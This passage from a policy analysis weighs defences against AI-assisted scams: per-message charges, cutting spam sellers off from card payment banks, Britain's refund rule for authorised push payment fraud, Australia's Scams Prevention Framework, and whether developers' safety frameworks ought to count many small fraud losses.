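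A charge in money would be harder to dodge with hijacked computers, though criminals could still send messages from hijacked accounts. It would also deter some scams much more than others. The feeble parcel scam earns half a cent per text, so a one-cent charge would make it unprofitable. But if one in 10,000 strangers eventually pays a romance scammer $2,000, each first contact is worth 20 cents, before other costs. If a better model doubled the share who pay, the charge would have to be 40 cents to cancel out that income, and an honest business writing to 1,000 new customers would pay $400. Message charges would work best against the crudest spam, which filters already handle fairly well.

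### Cutting off the money

Sellers of spam-advertised goods could register a new website within minutes for a few dollars, but they needed a bank that would take card payments. In a 2011 study, three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods, according to the follow-up, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012). The follow-up tracked 40 sales networks for two years to find out what happened when somebody attacked the networks' relationships with banks.

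An investigator working for a brand owner, such as a software company, made a test purchase of counterfeit goods, and the card record revealed the seller's bank. The brand owner then complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank unless it dealt with the seller. In nearly every case, the seller stopped using its account at that bank within 30 days of the complaint.

McCoy and colleagues made their own purchases to see what sellers did next. They also tracked accounts that went out of use without a complaint, which sometimes happens because a bank becomes wary or too many customers ask for refunds.

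| Next purchase after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The clearest effect of a complaint was to force sellers to find another bank. Almost the same share of sellers stopped taking payments altogether whether or not there was a complaint. But changing banks was expensive, because banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's income for three to six months, and a seller who has to leave can lose that money. In many cases the amount held exceeded $1 million.

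Counterfeit software sellers suffered most. After complaints about 16 of their accounts, no later purchase succeeded at six of them, compared with eight of 44 accounts without a complaint. Those numbers are small, but members of underground forums also reported that every network selling this software had closed. The campaign had pursued all the networks and every new account they opened. Action against online pharmacies was less consistent, and more of them survived.

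The survivors' countermeasures cost them sales. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generics, which gave the brand owner no grounds to complain but which customers might not recognise. A scammer who rewords a text to get past a filter suffers no such loss. McCoy reports in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that rogue payment companies later began sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

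Payment companies can also cut off lawful businesses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised PayPal for banning services that PayPal considered file-sharing services, such as Soulseek. The group argued that much of the web would lose the ability to take payments if companies cut off every service that people could use to infringe copyright.

The method should transfer best to operations like the dating apps, which need ordinary payment systems. It does little to stop scammers who take cryptocurrency.

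### Making banks pay for scams

In many larger scams, victims send the money themselves by bank transfer. In Britain, this is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Since October 2024, payment firms there have had to refund most victims who lose up to £85,000 through Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers. The sending and receiving firms share the cost.

The receiving firm's share matters because that firm holds the account, often a money mule's, that the scammer moves the money into. Before the rule, receiving firms had less reason to check who was opening accounts. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that smaller receiving firms had fraud rates by value 41 times those of the 14 largest banking groups.

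Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) says an independent review by Frontier Economics found that its reimbursement policy had cut losses by an estimated £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) puts the fall in losses at around 21%, which implies that losses would otherwise have been about £350 million a year.

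Other changes make the rule's effect harder to isolate. APP losses in the first half of 2024, before the rule began, were already 18% lower than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting. In October 2023, the regulator had also begun publishing each firm's record, which may have embarrassed some firms into acting. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) calls the refund rule a significant reason for firms' actions but not the only one.

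Scammers may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* concludes that the rule's benefits probably outweighed that shift and the firms' costs. It also notes that the £73 million saving equals less than 6% of Britain's total reported fraud losses in 2025, which were £1.3 billion.

One worry was that people would become careless if they expected a refund. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment fraud* (2026) reports no evidence of a significant effect. PSR figures (2026) show that firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. This is weaker evidence against carelessness, because it may just show that the standard of care required is low.

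The rule may do least to prevent small thefts. The saving works out at about £2,100 per scam prevented, while claims under the rule in its first 18 months averaged about £1,200, based on the regulator's figures. The comparison is rough, because some of the saving may have come from smaller losses in the scams that continued. But firms have more reason to stop one transfer of £10,000 than 20 transfers of £100, so a scammer who uses AI to take small amounts from many people might attract less attention.

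Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in 2025, is meant to cover phone companies and digital platforms as well as banks. These companies must take reasonable steps against scams and may have to compensate victims if they fail, but victims don't get an automatic refund. This could give a social network a reason to reject a scammer's advert before any bank is involved. The fall in Australian losses between 2022 and 2025 can't show whether the law works, because it existed for less than a year of that period.

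### Protecting the target

Under Lohn's formula, one more defence can cancel out a tenfold increase in attacks. In the earlier example, a thousand independent attempts had about a 63% chance of getting past three defences. A fourth defence of the same quality cuts that to under 10%, and the attacker would need ten thousand attempts to get back to 63%. Real defences help less when they fail together, as when an attacker uses one stolen administrator password to switch off several of them.

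Ordinary precautions, such as installing updates, were often enough to make the firewall attacker give up on a target. This protects those targets, but the attacker may attack others instead.

The total number of successful attacks falls once too few easy targets are left. If 60% of organizations are protected and attackers can't tell which, each success takes 2.5 times as many attempts as it would if none were protected. At 90%, it takes ten times as many. Automatic scanning weakens this effect because attackers can look for the unprotected 10% and attack only them. If a manufacturer made all its firewalls reject weak passwords, attackers would have no easy targets of that kind among them, and this wouldn't depend on thousands of customers taking action.

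AI can help in a similar way when it finds flaws before attackers do, as it did in curl. One fix can protect every user who installs it, while an attacker has to repeat the attack on each victim. But organizations often take weeks to install fixes.

Many people face scam attempts every day, so they would soon start to ignore warnings about each one. A bank could instead warn customers when they are about to send a large sum to a new recipient, which most people rarely do. This could also catch romance scams, whose friendly messages got past all three content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested. But the scammer may already have told the victim to expect a warning and ignore it, so the bank might also need to delay the payment or call the customer.

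### Should many small harms trigger stronger rules?

Developers' safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, based mostly on whether it has an ability that could help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Both companies also prohibit fraud and ban scammers, but a rise in the number of scams wouldn't by itself move a model into a higher risk category.

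Some rules address scale. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework treats a model as high-risk if it removes bottlenecks that keep cyberattacks from growing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last two can include many small acts. Mass fraud isn't one of the four, but developers are also supposed to look for further risks to society as a whole, and a company could decide that mass fraud is one of them.

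Suppose a framework covers only single events that do at least $10 billion of damage. If a model helped scammers take $500 each from 30 million people, it would contribute to $15 billion of losses, but the framework would not cover them because each theft would be a separate $500 event.

The best reason to keep the focus on catastrophe is that a society can learn from scams and correct its mistakes. After a bad year, banks can change their checks and refund victims, but deaths from a pandemic can't be reversed. A developer can also test a model for a dangerous ability before release, whereas total fraud depends on how many criminals use the model, how banks respond and what other models are available. If one company held back a model because of scams, scammers could use a competitor's or an open-weight one, so the public might lose a useful product with little reduction in fraud. Safety teams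 that had to measure every kind of harm might also have less time for the worst kinds.

The first reason to count small harms is that, as with spam, they fall mostly on people who never chose to deal with the sender or the developer. Capability tests can miss these harms entirely, because a model no better than last year's can do more damage if it costs a tenth as much. Developers also have information that banks and police lack, such as how many people a banned operation contacted.

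AI-caused losses would make a poor trigger because nobody can measure them well enough. A threshold based on the number of bans would be worse, since a developer could stay below it by looking less hard for misuse.

Outside auditors could avoid that problem by checking a random sample of accounts. If they found that five accounts in a sample of 10,000 were running scams, the estimated rate would be about 0.05%, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.12% because of chance. They could also record how long each operation had run and how many people it had contacted. The auditors would need strict privacy rules, and they would still miss misuse of open-weight models and some operations that look harmless when viewed from a single account.

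Such measures suit decisions made after a model's release better than the decision whether to release it. If the rate of misuse rose, a developer might have to check the identity of bulk customers, hold its resellers to the same standard or pay for more investigators. It could do all of this without changing its catastrophe thresholds. The main drawback would be extra checks for honest customers, which the developer could remove if later samples showed that they made no difference.
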